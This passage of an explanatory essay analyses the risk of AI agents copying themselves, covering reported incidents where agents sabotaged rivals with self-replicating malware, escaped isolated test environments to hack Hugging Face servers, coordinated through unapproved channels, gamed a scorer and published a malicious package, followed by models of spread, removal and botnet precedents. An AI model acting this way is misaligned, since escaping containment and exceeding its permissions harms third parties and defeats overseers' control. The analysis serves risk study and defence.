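Copying may also help an agent when somebody keeps deleting its work. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment, published in August, that produced this situation. The researchers started three instances of the same Claude model and told each to rewrite one shared program in a different programming language. At first, no instance knew the others existed. The researchers tested each model in 120 four-hour runs. They based the setup on behaviour they had seen in real use.

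Every model tested quickly took other agents' changes for deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage those agents. Agents disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly found and stopped rival programs, and disguised their own code as another agent's. Anthropic calls some of this code self-replicating malware, but doesn't say how many runs it appeared in or how far it spread.

SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes an experiment in which the malware copied itself but not the agents. Like a classic worm, a script of this kind has no model inside it. The experiment shows how an ordinary coding task can give an agent a reason to copy things. If a rival keeps killing a program, it makes sense to run several copies that restart one another. An agent whose rivals were shutting down the agent itself would have the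 same reason to copy itself, although nobody has reported a run in which that happened.

The objection about prompting is weaker here because the agents were told to translate a program, and they came up with the malware themselves. But Anthropic built the clash into the experiment, so the results can't show how often agents clash in practice.

Newer models handled the conflict better. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, whereas most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent locking the others out or never settled. Some agents apologised in writing, cleaned up their malicious code and asked for a human. This is encouraging, but the Mythos models often locked their rivals out before making peace, and in four hours on an open network, a copying program could do a lot before a truce.

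### Failed containment

The largest containment failure that AI companies disclosed in the summer of 2026 involved Hugging Face, an online library of AI models. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a given software flaw and retrieve a hidden string, the "flag", as proof. The company started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone and without internet access.

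Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any model. Agents stuck on these tasks learned to leave notes for one another in an internal store of software packages. On 8 July they used a previously unknown flaw in that store to reach the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, they broke into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July and ran code on 41 servers. OpenAI didn't connect the break-in to its own agents until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had made it public.

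Three outside investigators then spent six days at OpenAI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, of which some 700 joined the attack. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They had already worked out how to generate the flag for any task, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing.

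OpenAI names four causes in the models' behaviour. Training had sometimes rewarded cheating, the agents rarely gave up on impossible tasks, they communicated through unapproved channels, and they adopted goals from one another. One agent had held back from running code on Hugging Face's systems because it judged this unauthorised, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO". OpenAI had also run the agents without the safeguards it uses for customers. In a later test, the instructions and scaffold from its commercial products reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

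OpenAI's account mentions no agent that copied its weights or started another instance of itself, although it doesn't rule this out. The closest thing to self-copying on Hugging Face's side was the attackers' control software. The agents kept running on OpenAI's machines and directed the captured servers through a small script. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a description of this control system as "self-migrating", but the program that migrated was ordinary software with no model inside.

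Something closer to reproduction happened on the message board. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), the agent that founded the board was running out of computing budget and handed its work to a fresh agent, which went on to direct hundreds of others. OpenAI's test, not the founder, had launched this new agent with the same task, and it came across the board about ten hours after the board began. Only notes passed between the two, much like the memory files in a personality copy. The project continued after the founder handed it over, although no agent had copied itself.

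Of the three conditions, the agents clearly met one, access to outside machines. It is less certain that they had the ability to copy themselves, since no account shows that they could reach their own weights, though they might have installed an open-weight model instead. They probably lacked a reason. An agent that is running out of budget before finishing its task could benefit from a successor, but OpenAI kept starting new agents anyway. In a setting where no one did that, the same persistence might have given the agents a reason to copy themselves.

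Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, expects the remaining gaps to close soon. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra wrote in late August that leading agents would probably be able to keep a hidden, lasting deployment running inside an AI company within six months. The company's own machines would hold both the weights and the processors to run them. This is a personal forecast of what agents could do, though, and the agents in July made little effort to hide from people.

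Anthropic's cases began more simply, with a test network that its partner had left open to the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) states that Claude did not copy itself out or deliberately try to escape in any of the three, but one of them still shows how code can spread by accident. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library for the programming language Python, to win its exercise. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one belonging to a security company that had no part in the test. Along the way, the model needed a phone number to open an email account and tried several ways to get the money for one, but failed.

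Anthropic had told Claude that there was no internet access, and at first it explained these incidents as Claude mistaking real systems for part of the simulation. It withdrew much of that explanation after a longer investigation, which also found a fourth incident. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model mostly continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes the problem as biased reasoning combined with recklessness in pursuit of the task. It found no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the exercise.

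Both companies' incidents therefore show agents overstepping to finish an assigned job. This makes accidental copying easier to imagine, because the agent needs no goal of its own, but it also makes copying less likely in any particular run, because few jobs are easier with a second copy. There may be more such cases on record than the public knows of. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Meta also said its models had hacked real systems during testing.

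### A release that outruns its maker

Software was spreading by accident long before AI agents existed. On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm to show how weak network security was. He meant it to spread widely without attracting attention. The worm checked whether each machine already had a copy and normally left it alone if it did. Morris worried that administrators would stop the worm by making their machines falsely report a copy, so he programmed it to copy itself anyway every seventh time a machine reported one.

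An American appeals court upheld Morris's conviction in 1991. *United States v. Morris* explains that he expected surplus copies to be cleared whenever owners restarted their machines, typically every week or two, but badly underestimated how often the worm would query the same machine. In a hypothetical example, a machine queried seven times a day would gain one copy a day under the one-in-seven rule, and a weekly restart would keep the number small. At 700 queries a day, it would gain a hundred. Each extra copy would then send its own queries, creating still more copies.

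The worm slowed or crashed machines at universities, military sites and medical research facilities. The usual estimate that it infected 6,000 machines, a tenth of the internet at the time, began as a guess. Once Morris realised what was happening, he and a friend sent anonymous instructions for stopping the worm, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late.

In this case, a person supplied the ability, the reason and the access, and the accident came from one badly chosen number. Anyone who released a self-copying agent today, for a crime or a stunt, would have to guess at similar numbers without being able to test them at full scale. If a limit were written into the agent's instructions, the model might also ignore it, as Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-32B ignored the ban on using the cluster's resources.

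The same thing could happen to a careful researcher who never meant to release anything. The Toronto group ran its worm on an isolated network, but Anthropic and its testing partner also thought theirs was isolated. Researchers in a replication experiment deliberately give the agent the ability and the reason to copy itself, so a mistake like the one at Anthropic's partner would give it the access it lacks. This may be the most plausible route to a first accident, because it needs only an ordinary human error.

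### Small rates and large numbers

Suppose that one agent run in ten million met all three conditions and ended in an unintended copy. A billion runs would then produce 100 such events on average:

1,000,000,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 100

The rate in this example is invented, because nobody has measured how often agents copy themselves without anyone intending it. The true rate could be thousands of times lower or considerably higher. The example shows only that even a very low rate is not reassuring when the number of runs is large enough.

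Estimating the rate of each of the three conditions separately and multiplying the results could give a combined rate that is much too low, because the conditions tend to occur together. People give the most capable agents the most access and the longest, hardest tasks, where a copy is most likely to be useful.

The events would also come in clusters, because agents that run on the same model tend to make the same choice in the same situation. In another experiment from its August study, Anthropic found that when 30 agents started at the same time, 18 independently picked the same name for their branch of a project. An average of 100 events could therefore mean years with none, followed by hundreds in one week after a new model or a changed instruction. The Hugging Face incident followed this pattern. Hundreds of agents joined the attack within days, after one message board gave them all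 the same opportunity.

Anthropic's records come closest to a real count. In a widened investigation, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts of training runs, tests and other activity, and found no incident as serious as the four it already knew about. At the invented rate of one in ten million, that many transcripts should have contained about 48 accidental copies, if each counted as one run. This is some evidence that the rate in such settings is lower, but it is weak evidence about agents in general use. The search looked for signs of internet access, so it could have missed copying inside a closed network, and many of the runs took place in environments where the agent had nowhere to copy itself. A customer's agent with a cloud account and a budget already has the access that most of those runs lacked, and no company has published a comparable search of such agents' activity.

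## What would make a population of copies grow or die out?

An accidental copy matters much less if it never makes another. Whether its line lasts depends on the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of new copies each copy makes. The term comes from epidemiology, where it means the average number of people one infected person infects. If R stays below 1, the population dies out, though it can do some damage first. At R = 0.8, a line that starts with a single copy averages five copies in total, including the first, and at R = 0.95 it averages twenty. If R is above 1, the population may grow, but it may also die out by chance while it is still small.

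### How much depends on luck

A branching model shows how large a part luck plays. It assumes that each copy makes a random number of new copies, independently of all the others. Let q be the chance that the line of one copy eventually dies out. If the copy makes k new copies, its line dies out only if all k of their lines do, and the chance of that is q multiplied by itself k times. Averaging over the possible values of k gives an equation for q. If those values follow a Poisson distribution, the usual choice for counts of independent events, the equation is

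q = exp(R(q − 1))

When R is above 1, the probability q that a line dies out is the solution below 1. With R = 1.5, q is about 0.42. More than half of that risk is the 22% chance that the first copy makes no copies at all. Five independent lines all die out with probability 0.42⁵, or about 0.013.

| R | Chance that one line dies out | Chance that five independent lines all die out |
|---|---|---|
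| 0.8 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.1 | 82% | 38% |
| 1.5 | 42% | 1.3% |
| 2 | 20% | 0.03% |
| 3 | 6% | Less than one in a million |

If each copy makes 1.5 new copies on average (R = 1.5), a line started by a single accident has a fair chance of dying out, but someone who deliberately starts five lines will almost certainly get at least one that grows.

The Poisson assumption probably makes survival look too likely. Suppose R is still 1.5, but three copies in four make no further copies and the fourth makes six. The chance that one line dies out then rises from 42% to 83%. AI copies might well be this uneven, since a copy that lands on a machine with a powerful graphics processor can do far more than one that doesn't.

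The model also assumes that targets never run out. In the week-long worm experiment by Guan and colleagues, the number of copies rose roughly in a straight line at first, then levelled off as only the harder machines remained. A branching process with R above 1 would have grown faster and faster. R can't be estimated from the final totals either, because any worm that fills a closed network ends up with an average of just below 1 copy made per agent, however fast it spread at first. In this experiment, an average run produced 20.4 copies from one original, so the average was 20.4/21.4, or 0.95. Researchers would have to measure R early, while most of the targets are still free.

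Defenders also learn, so R can start above 1 and fall below it once they know what to look for. The 1.3% figure for five lines holds only if the lines are independent. Five copies of one model at the same cloud provider share weaknesses, and one software update might stop them all. If they always failed together, the chance of extinction would be 42%, the same as for one line.

### From success rates to R

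The success rates in the laboratory experiments are not values of R, because a copy can try more than once. If each success adds one copy, then

R = (survival time ÷ time per attempt) × chance that an attempt succeeds

Air and colleagues put the time for each replication at 30 to 60 minutes. They compare this with the median time before a company detects an intrusion, which was 10 days in a 2024 report from the security company Mandiant. A copy that lasted 10 days and tried to replicate once an hour would make 240 attempts, so R would be above 1 if more than one attempt in 240 succeeded. Copies on cheap household devices would need to succeed far more often, because setup would take days, according to an Anthropic estimate reported by Tom's Hardware. The table shows the success rate at which R equals 1.

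| Where the copy runs | Time per attempt | If copies last 1 day | If copies last 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre processor | 1 hour | 4% | 0.4% |
| TV boxes, Qwen3.5-9B | 28–51 hours | No time for one attempt | 12–21% |
| TV boxes, Gemma4-26B | 71–150 hours | No time for one attempt | 30–63% |

The first row is probably too favourable to the copies. The one-hour figure comes from tests where the researchers had already named the target, and finding a suitable one could take much longer. The ten days may also be too long, since a copy could be easier to notice than most intruders, which don't send a 119-gigabyte file across the network or keep a graphics processor busy around the clock. But Air and colleagues say both are routine at companies that work with AI, so a copy might not stand out there.

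Some copies would never try to replicate. In Palisade's chain tests, Qwen3.5-122B refused in none of its 114 runs against the second machine but in 327 of its 421 runs against the third. A copy that refuses leaves no descendants, so refusals this frequent would greatly lower R unless someone had trained the model not to refuse.

The best data on removal come from ordinary malware. Mirai was a botnet, a network of home routers and cameras that criminals hijacked in 2016. According to NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?*, quarantine by internet providers cleared 92% of Mirai infections in 14 days, compared with 74% when nobody notified the customers. If owners clean their devices at a steady rate, the average infection would last about 5.5 days with quarantine and 10.4 days without notification. Quarantine would therefore cut R almost in half, enough to bring it from 1.5 down to 0.8. This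 reduction would matter most for slow copies on household devices, which might attempt to copy themselves only a few times. A fast copy that makes hundreds of attempts could lose half of them and still have an R well above 1.

### When copies help one another

The discussion so far has treated each copy as working alone. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) models agents that pool their discoveries, as the agents in the Hugging Face incident did. In its simplest case, there is no pooling, and each agent makes one attempt per time interval. An attempt succeeds with probability s, a success adds κ agents on average, and the population loses a fraction μ of its members in each interval. Whatever its size, the population grows if κs is greater than μ, or equivalently if R = κs/μ is above 1.

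With collaboration, it does. Crawley and Tanaka assume that N agents working together succeed with probability

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀) × (N/N₀)^(−β)

where p₀ is the success rate at some tested size N₀, and β measures how much the agents gain from working together. The population grows once p(N) exceeds μ/κ, which happens above a critical size:

N_crit = N₀ × ((1 − p₀)/(1 − μ/κ))^(1/β)

In one example, a laboratory tests 16 agents that succeed 10% of the time, but growth requires a success rate of 20%. With β set at 0.035, doubling the population lowers the chance of failure by only about 2.4%. Even so, a population of more than about 463 agents would grow, while the original 16 would die out. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who found with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish survive longer in a group than alone.

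If AI agents behave this way, a lone accidental copy is less dangerous than the branching model suggests, and a large group that escapes together is more dangerous. A safety test on a few agents then couldn't rule out growth in a larger group.

But the critical size is very sensitive to β. Halving β in the example raises the critical size from 463 to about 13,400, and doubling β lowers it to about 86. Nobody has measured β for self-copying. Crawley and Tanaka call their model a toy theory. They note that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, but that its published results on security tasks cover groups of at most 16.

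They also assume that large and small populations lose members at the same rate, which seems doubtful because a thousand agents exchanging messages are easier to notice than ten. In the example, the population must grow 29-fold for its success rate to double. If the loss rate also doubled over that range, the population would still be shrinking. Crawley and Tanaka suggest letting losses vary with size as a natural extension, and how they vary may well determine whether a critical size exists.

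### Money and processors

A copy also needs compute to run on. In 2024 METR published a threat model for "rogue replication", which Air and colleagues summarise as autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown. Such agents would need an income, a way to turn it into compute, and a way to stay hidden while doing both.

Air and colleagues estimate that renting a single A100, the data-centre processor that ran Qwen3.6-27B, costs $1 to $2 an hour. A copy would have to earn $24 to $48 a day to keep running, and about the same amount again for each new copy it supported. A skilled person can easily earn that, but an agent has to earn it without a legal identity. In one of Anthropic's testing incidents, Mythos 5 could not get the money for a phone number.

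Crime is an obvious source of income, and online fraud is hard to stop. Spending the proceeds on compute is probably harder than earning them, since cloud providers can check who their customers are and close accounts. More copies can do more work, but they also leave more traces, so the difficulty grows with the population. Agents could split into many small cells with separate accounts and different security habits, so that discovering one didn't expose the rest. Police have rarely managed to eliminate criminal hacker networks organized this way. It therefore seems easier for rogue agents to keep a small population going than to build a large one. Even a fairly large population would have far fewer processors than the leading AI companies.

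Agents that break into machines don't have to rent them. Guan and colleagues point out that each new infection costs the attacker nothing, because the victims pay for the computing. Criminals already profit from stolen computing by mining cryptocurrency on other people's machines, a precedent that Crawley and Tanaka also cite.

But copies that steal computing power instead of paying for it are limited by the shortage of suitable machines. In the Toronto network, only 5 of the 33 machines counted as having a graphics processor. During the week-long runs, a shared pool of the researchers' own processors ran the model for every copy, so a worm relying on a few captured machines might have spread more slowly. In a separate test with real processors attached, the worm set up the model and a working copy in 22 of 32 attempts. Air and colleagues think that only a small fraction of reachable servers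 on the open internet have suitable processors, although the fraction is growing.

Completing the whole cycle takes more skill than copying. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports METR's estimate that autonomous replication would require an agent that can complete tasks that take a person weeks. GPT-5, released in August 2025, could complete about half of software tasks that take a person about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Air and colleagues cite a later METR finding that this task length doubles roughly every four months. If that pace had held, it would have reached about 36 hours, close to a full working week, by December 2026, and would reach three working weeks about seven months later. Palisade's agents needed less than an hour per copy, but they didn't have to earn money or keep an account open.

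Agents have a much simpler resource problem if they run on processors that a company already pays for, because they need no income. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the risks from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR found it plausible that these agents had both the ability and a reason to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents keeps working on its own without anyone knowing (summarised in METR's *Progress Report*, 2026). However, the company can switch its processors off, and the population could not outgrow them without escaping the company's systems. A minimal deployment is also a long way from a growing population, so METR's conclusion is evidence about how one might start, but little evidence about R.

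### Many copies can do very little work

The number of copies is a poor measure of what a population can do. In Anthropic's test, 15 TV boxes together ran one copy of Gemma at 0.39 tokens a second, or about 34,000 tokens a day. Based on Anthropic's estimate of the setup time, installing another copy would take roughly 100,000 to 210,000 tokens, so each attempt would take one group three to six days of uninterrupted work. A thousand such groups would produce 390 tokens a second. Tom's Hardware, citing Anthropic's figures, reports that two million boxes would match about 40 H100 chips, so the 15,000 boxes in these groups would do the work of about a third of one chip. The work would also be split among a thousand slow agents, each taking days over a task that a copy on a good processor finishes in an hour.

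It is debatable whether such a group counts as a copy. Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech, whom Bonifacic interviewed, called Anthropic's talk of self-replication "somewhat of a misnomer", partly because the model runs in pieces on several devices. Splitting the model also affects R. If each of the 15 boxes holds a necessary piece and has a 95% chance of staying online through a setup, all 15 stay online only 46% of the time. A replicator could keep spare pieces on other boxes, but each copy would then need more boxes.

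If the number of copies doubled every 28 hours, the fastest setup speed, they could spread from one device to more than two million in 21 doublings, or less than a month. Tom's Hardware calculates that infecting two million devices at that speed would take about 6,300 years, but that figure is for one agent working alone, and each new copy could share the work. The one-month estimate assumes that every attempt succeeds and nobody removes any copies, and Anthropic's researchers expected a doubling time of days.

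Palisade's simulator gives a much more alarming picture. It uses the success rates and copying times from the group's experiments, and assumes that each copy goes on to make more and that the supply of targets is unlimited. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that Claude Opus produced 13,000 copies within 12 hours in this scenario. A population would reach roughly that number if every copy tried to copy itself every 45 minutes and 81% of attempts succeeded, which was Opus 4.6's rate in the experiments.

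But in those experiments Opus installed Qwen3.5-122B rather than itself, and Qwen succeeded in only 19% of its own attempts. If one Opus agent kept installing Qwen at the 81% rate, and the Qwen copies reproduced at 19%, there would be about 65 copies after 12 hours. The figure of 13,000 therefore applies only to a model as capable as Opus that can also copy its own weights, and nobody has shown such a model.

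The assumption about targets would also fail quickly. Another 12 hours at the same pace would bring the total to about 169 million copies, but Guan and colleagues estimate that the classes of processor they used have shipped in the millions.

The simulated copies would have far more computing power than the imagined botnet of TV boxes. Each copy of Qwen3.5-122B ran on two H100s, so 13,000 copies would occupy 26,000 chips, which would rent for $65,000 to $104,000 an hour. Two million TV boxes would hold about 133,000 copies, ten times as many, but have the computing power of only 40 H100s, less than a six-hundredth as much.

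### What researchers have measured

| Factor | Effect on R | Measured? |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of breaking in and installing a copy | Raises it | Yes, but only on undefended machines with planted flaws |
| Time per attempt | Lowers it as the time grows | 30–60 minutes on servers (Air and colleagues); only estimated for TV boxes |
| Refusals | Lower it | Yes, from 0% to 78% for the same model at different steps in a chain |
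| Supply of reachable, vulnerable machines that can run the model | Raises it | No |
| Speed of removal | Lowers it | For ordinary malware such as Mirai, not for AI copies |
| Collaboration between copies | Raises it | Not for self-copying |
| Earning money and keeping accounts | Raises it | Mostly in simulated services |
| Defenders learning from earlier copies | Lowers it over time | No |

The two largest unknowns are how often an attempt would succeed against machines that nobody had prepared and how long a copy would last. Suppose a copy on a server makes one attempt an hour, succeeds between 0.1% and 30% of the time, and lasts between one hour and ten days. R could then range from 0.001 to 72. More demonstrations on weak targets would hardly narrow that range. A test against ordinary, monitored company networks would narrow it more, because researchers could measure both how often attempts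 succeed and how soon defenders remove the copies.

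## Why would copies be hard to remove once they had spread?

Undoing the spread of AI copies could mean stopping further growth, removing every copy, or repairing the damage. To stop growth, defenders only have to keep R below 1. To remove every copy, they also have to find the slow, hidden and dormant ones, which hardly affect R. Repairing the damage is a separate problem, because deleting a program doesn't bring back stolen money or make leaked medical records private again.

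The claim that nobody could recall the copies means only that nobody could remove every one of them. Ten copies that sat on forgotten machines and never multiplied might be impossible to recall, but they would hardly matter. The irreversibility argument therefore also depends on the surviving copies being able to multiply again, so that people would have to keep suppressing them. "Irreversible" here means that the spread could not be undone at a cost or within a time that society would accept, so irreversibility is a matter of degree.

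*We might be dropping the ball on autonomous replication and adaptation* argues that people could not get rid of an agent once it could support itself and evade shutdown. Restarting every cloud provider's machines wouldn't be enough, because the agent could lie dormant on a private computer, or somebody could download the model and launch it again. Switching off the internet would halt the world's logistics and eventually starve cities. The essay argues this less confidently for agents that adapt poorly, and suggests that people could stop those if the disruption became bad enough.

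### What would keep copies going

A full copy keeps running when the original stops, so Air and colleagues conclude that there would be "no single off switch" and defenders would have to disable every copy. Guan and colleagues make the same point about their worm.

Even without a central off switch, defenders could disrupt the copies in other ways. The Toronto worm, for example, relied on the few machines with graphics processors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a well-distributed worm might keep running after its original source is gone, but that isolating machines, cancelling stolen passwords and repairing flaws would still cut its routes.

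Each of those measures takes longer when the copies are in different countries. Palisade's chain crossed four countries and three hosting companies in under three hours. A court can order a company in its own country to delete a copy, but to remove a copy abroad it may need help from a foreign police force with other priorities. Such requests can take weeks, while a copy on a good processor may need less than an hour to make another.

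Many owners would not know they had a copy. In Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026), Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, describes an agent that leaves its developer's hardware for a machine whose owner pays the bills without realising what is running there. This is easy to imagine with a TV box that still plays films and harder with an expensive data-centre processor, although a large company might overlook even that.

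Other owners would know that their machines were running a copy and would want to keep it. *We might be dropping the ball* predicts that many people will value such agents as very capable assistants. A firm whose agent earned money would say that its copies were legitimate, and it might be right about most of them. Defenders would then need legal grounds for removing the copies, as well as a list of the machines running them.

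None of these obstacles requires an agent to resist removal. *Can't we just unplug it?* calls the difficulty of shutting systems down "un-unpluggability", and separates it from the more technical worry that a system will often do better at its task if it stops people from switching it off.

An agent that did adapt to removal attempts would be even harder to remove. If owners repaired one flaw, it could look for another way in, and owners are slow to install repairs anyway. The fix for the flaw behind WannaCry, a worm that hit hundreds of thousands of systems in 2017, had been available for months before the attack. In Palisade's tests, the agents also moved the weights in several ways and set up each copy differently, so a search for one pattern would have missed some copies.

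There is little evidence for this last mechanism, however. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, the Toronto results are stronger evidence of adaptation than of covert operation. No published experiment has measured how well an agent survives an opponent who keeps changing the defences, which is a different skill from working out how to enter an unfamiliar machine.

### The arithmetic of a clean-up

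Suppose there are 1,000 copies, and defenders find each one with probability 0.99, independently of the others. On average ten survive. The chance that none do is

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

or about one in 23,000. If the survivors double every three days, ten copies become 1,000 again after log₂(100) ≈ 6.6 doublings, which takes about 20 days.

| Chance of finding each copy | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survive | Time to grow back to 1,000 |
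|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | Practically zero | 10 days |
| 99% | 10 | 0.004% | 20 days |
| 99.9% | 1 | 37% | 30 days from a single survivor |
| 99.99% | 0.1 | 90% | 30 days from a single survivor |

The defenders have a much better chance if they repeat the clean-up every week instead of stopping after one. The survivors multiply about fivefold between clean-ups, so ten become 50, and the second clean-up leaves half a copy on average. The chance that the whole population is gone rises to about 61% after the second round and 98% after the third. Weekly clean-ups shrink a population that doubles every three days if each one removes more than about 80% of it. Removing 99% every 20 days works less well, since it only keeps the population level.

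Repeated clean-ups work in the example because every survivor has the same 99% chance of being found next time. Real survivors would probably be the copies that are hardest to find. If 990 copies are easy to find and ten are where defenders never look, the first clean-up still leaves ten survivors. Later clean-ups catch any new copies that land in easy places, but the hidden ten remain. The clean-ups then control growth for as long as somebody keeps paying for them, but they never remove every copy.

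A shared weakness changes the result even more. Suppose a single measure has a 99% chance of disabling every copy and otherwise disables none. The average number of survivors is still ten, but the chance of complete removal is now 99% instead of 0.004%. A weakness shared by only some of the copies also helps. If one measure is certain to disable 950 copies, and defenders hunt the other 50 separately with a 99% chance of removing each, they remove every copy about 61% of the time.

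AI copies could share many weaknesses. They might all rent model access from the same company, depend on the same flaw to enter machines, or run the model on the same software, which might have a bug that defenders could use to stop it. Copies of one model also tend to behave alike, and Palisade's Qwen copies refused far more often at one step of the chain than at another. If defenders understood why, they might be able to trigger refusals deliberately, although nobody has shown this working on a population that had already spread.

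So the one-in-23,000 figure shows how badly hunting copies one by one works when they have nothing in common that defenders can use, and it shouldn't be taken as an estimate for a real population.

### The record of ordinary malware

Criminals have run botnets since the internet's early days, and The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) points out that botnets are still around. Individual botnets have had very different fates.

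| Malware | Machines infected | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Conficker | Several million in 2009 | Nearly a million still infected about six years later |
| Mirai | About 600,000 at its peak in late 2016 | Police caught its authors; descendants are still active |
| WannaCry | Hundreds of thousands within days in May 2017 | One web address stopped the main outbreak |
| Emotet | More than 1.6 million in 2020–21 | Police deleted it in April 2021; criminals had rebuilt it by November |
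| A network of Android TV devices | 74,000 in 2023, over 10 million by mid-2025 | Google dismantled it |
| Kimwolf | More than 1.8 million in 2025 | Anthropic used it as the model for its estimate |

Conficker is the best evidence that infections can last. It began spreading through Windows computers in November 2008, a month after Microsoft had released a fix. An alliance of companies and researchers soon took over the web addresses it was meant to receive instructions from, and its makers abandoned it. Yet researchers at Delft University of Technology counted nearly a million infected machines in 2015. If the peak was as low as five million, the number halved only about every two and a half years. The Delft group found that national clean-up campaigns had made no visible difference, and that infections disappeared more slowly than people replaced old Windows XP computers.

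Conficker persisted but did not grow back. It had no operator, fewer and fewer machines had the flaw it needed, and the remaining copies did little harm by themselves. It also used so little of a computer's power that owners had no reason to look for it, whereas an AI copy that kept a processor busy all day would give them one. Conficker is therefore a better guide to dormant weight files, or to small scaffold-only copies, than to a working population of full copies.

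The quickest successes exploited weaknesses that the copies shared. WannaCry checked a web address before spreading and stopped if the address was in use. A researcher, Marcus Hutchins, registered the address, and most of the spread ended that day. Against Emotet, police in eight countries seized the servers that controlled the network, then used its own update system to send every reachable machine a file that deleted the malware. This second method wouldn't work against copies that take no orders from a central server.

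Taking away the controller often leaves the machines as vulnerable as before. Jacobs (2025) describes one case in *The rise of mega botnets weaponizing hacked devices for internet-scale attacks*. After American prosecutors charged a 22-year-old from Oregon with using a botnet to knock the social network X offline, other criminals raced to take over as many as 95,000 of the freed devices. A rival botnet called Aisuru got more than a quarter of them and used them for some of the largest attacks on record.

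Aisuru descends from Mirai, and this malware family is the closest precedent for an open-weight AI model. Mirai ran only in a device's working memory, so a restart removed it, although an unprotected device could be reinfected within minutes. In autumn 2016 one of its authors published the source code. Police could still catch the authors and owners could still clean their devices, but nobody could withdraw the code, and other people have built on it ever since.

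The TV-device network shows how large a botnet can become before anyone stops it. By Jacobs's figures, it doubled about every three and a half months for two years and passed ten million devices, though this growth was slow enough to allow a response at almost any point. Kimwolf reached 1.8 million devices and, according to Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*, briefly ranked above Google in a chart of the most visited sites. Software can evidently spread for years on poorly secured household devices with few people noticing or caring.

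On this record, defenders can usually stop a particular outbreak from growing and can sometimes remove nearly all of it, but they have never eliminated botnets in general. But the recoveries mostly depended on people. Criminals rebuilt Emotet and recaptured the Oregon machines. Self-copying agents would have to recover on their own unless someone chose to restart them.

### Who could switch off which copies

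A personality copy is the easiest kind to stop running, because the company that supplies its model can close the account. But it is also the hardest kind to eliminate, since its few text files could sit in any backup. *Personality self replicators* considers such agents an unlikely existential threat, but expects them to cause harm much as computer viruses do and to be about as hard to shut down.

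That comparison seems too pessimistic while the copies depend on a few companies, but reasonable if they can switch suppliers. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, reports that Anthropic has seen several malicious users switch to open models after running into Claude's safeguards. An agent with the same aim could do the same, though it would have to run on a weaker model. A company can also only cut off what it notices, and OpenAI took about a week to connect the Hugging Face break-in to agents on its own machines.

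Full copies and substitutes have no model supplier to cut them off, but the cloud company can still delete those on rented machines, and the owner can delete those on stolen ones. Monitoring model queries would still catch personality copies, and shutting down a server still stops whatever runs on it, so *The AI Risk Spectrum* goes too far when it concludes that reliable replication would make these measures ineffective. However, neither measure is enough to deal with a whole population.

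Published weights are a separate matter. Thousands of people have downloaded the larger open-weight models, and no company or government can make all of them delete the file. Nothing has to be spreading for this to be true. Release and replication are therefore two irreversible steps, and either can happen without the other:

- An open-weight model that never copies itself is beyond recall from the day of its release, but it does nothing on any machine until someone runs it.
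- A company's private model could copy itself around the company's own servers. If no copy left the building, the company could still delete all of them, and the weights would remain secret.
- If the private model's copies escaped, the escape would also amount to a release, because whoever found one on their machine would have the weights.

Removing the rogue copies of a model that is already public would not prevent another outbreak. If defenders removed every rogue copy of Qwen3.6-27B, anyone could still start a new outbreak, because the model's release cannot be undone. The clean-up would be worth doing anyway for the harm it prevented.

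### The dispute over a persistent botnet

The idea of AI copies that nobody can remove reached a wide public on 12 September 2026, when Dario Amodei of Anthropic published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the essay called on the AI industry to slow down and committed Anthropic to the first of three steps. Amodei started from the swarm of agents that had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that in 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the whole internet with "a persistent botnet", possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage (quoted in full in NDTV's *AI Swarm Could Take Over Internet In 6 To 12 Months*).

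Amodei described what a swarm might be able to do but did not predict that it would happen, and Sabin notes that the essay gave few specifics about how. Anthropic gave some in its October study, saying that a self-copying model would be "challenging to shut down, since there's no centralized point to shut off". In Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* (2026), Zhengxiong Li of the University of Colorado Denver took a similar view of copies that run on many devices without depending on a central service. According to Cybernews, Anthropic concluded in the study that people should make such spread difficult and also prepare for replicators that are "here to stay".

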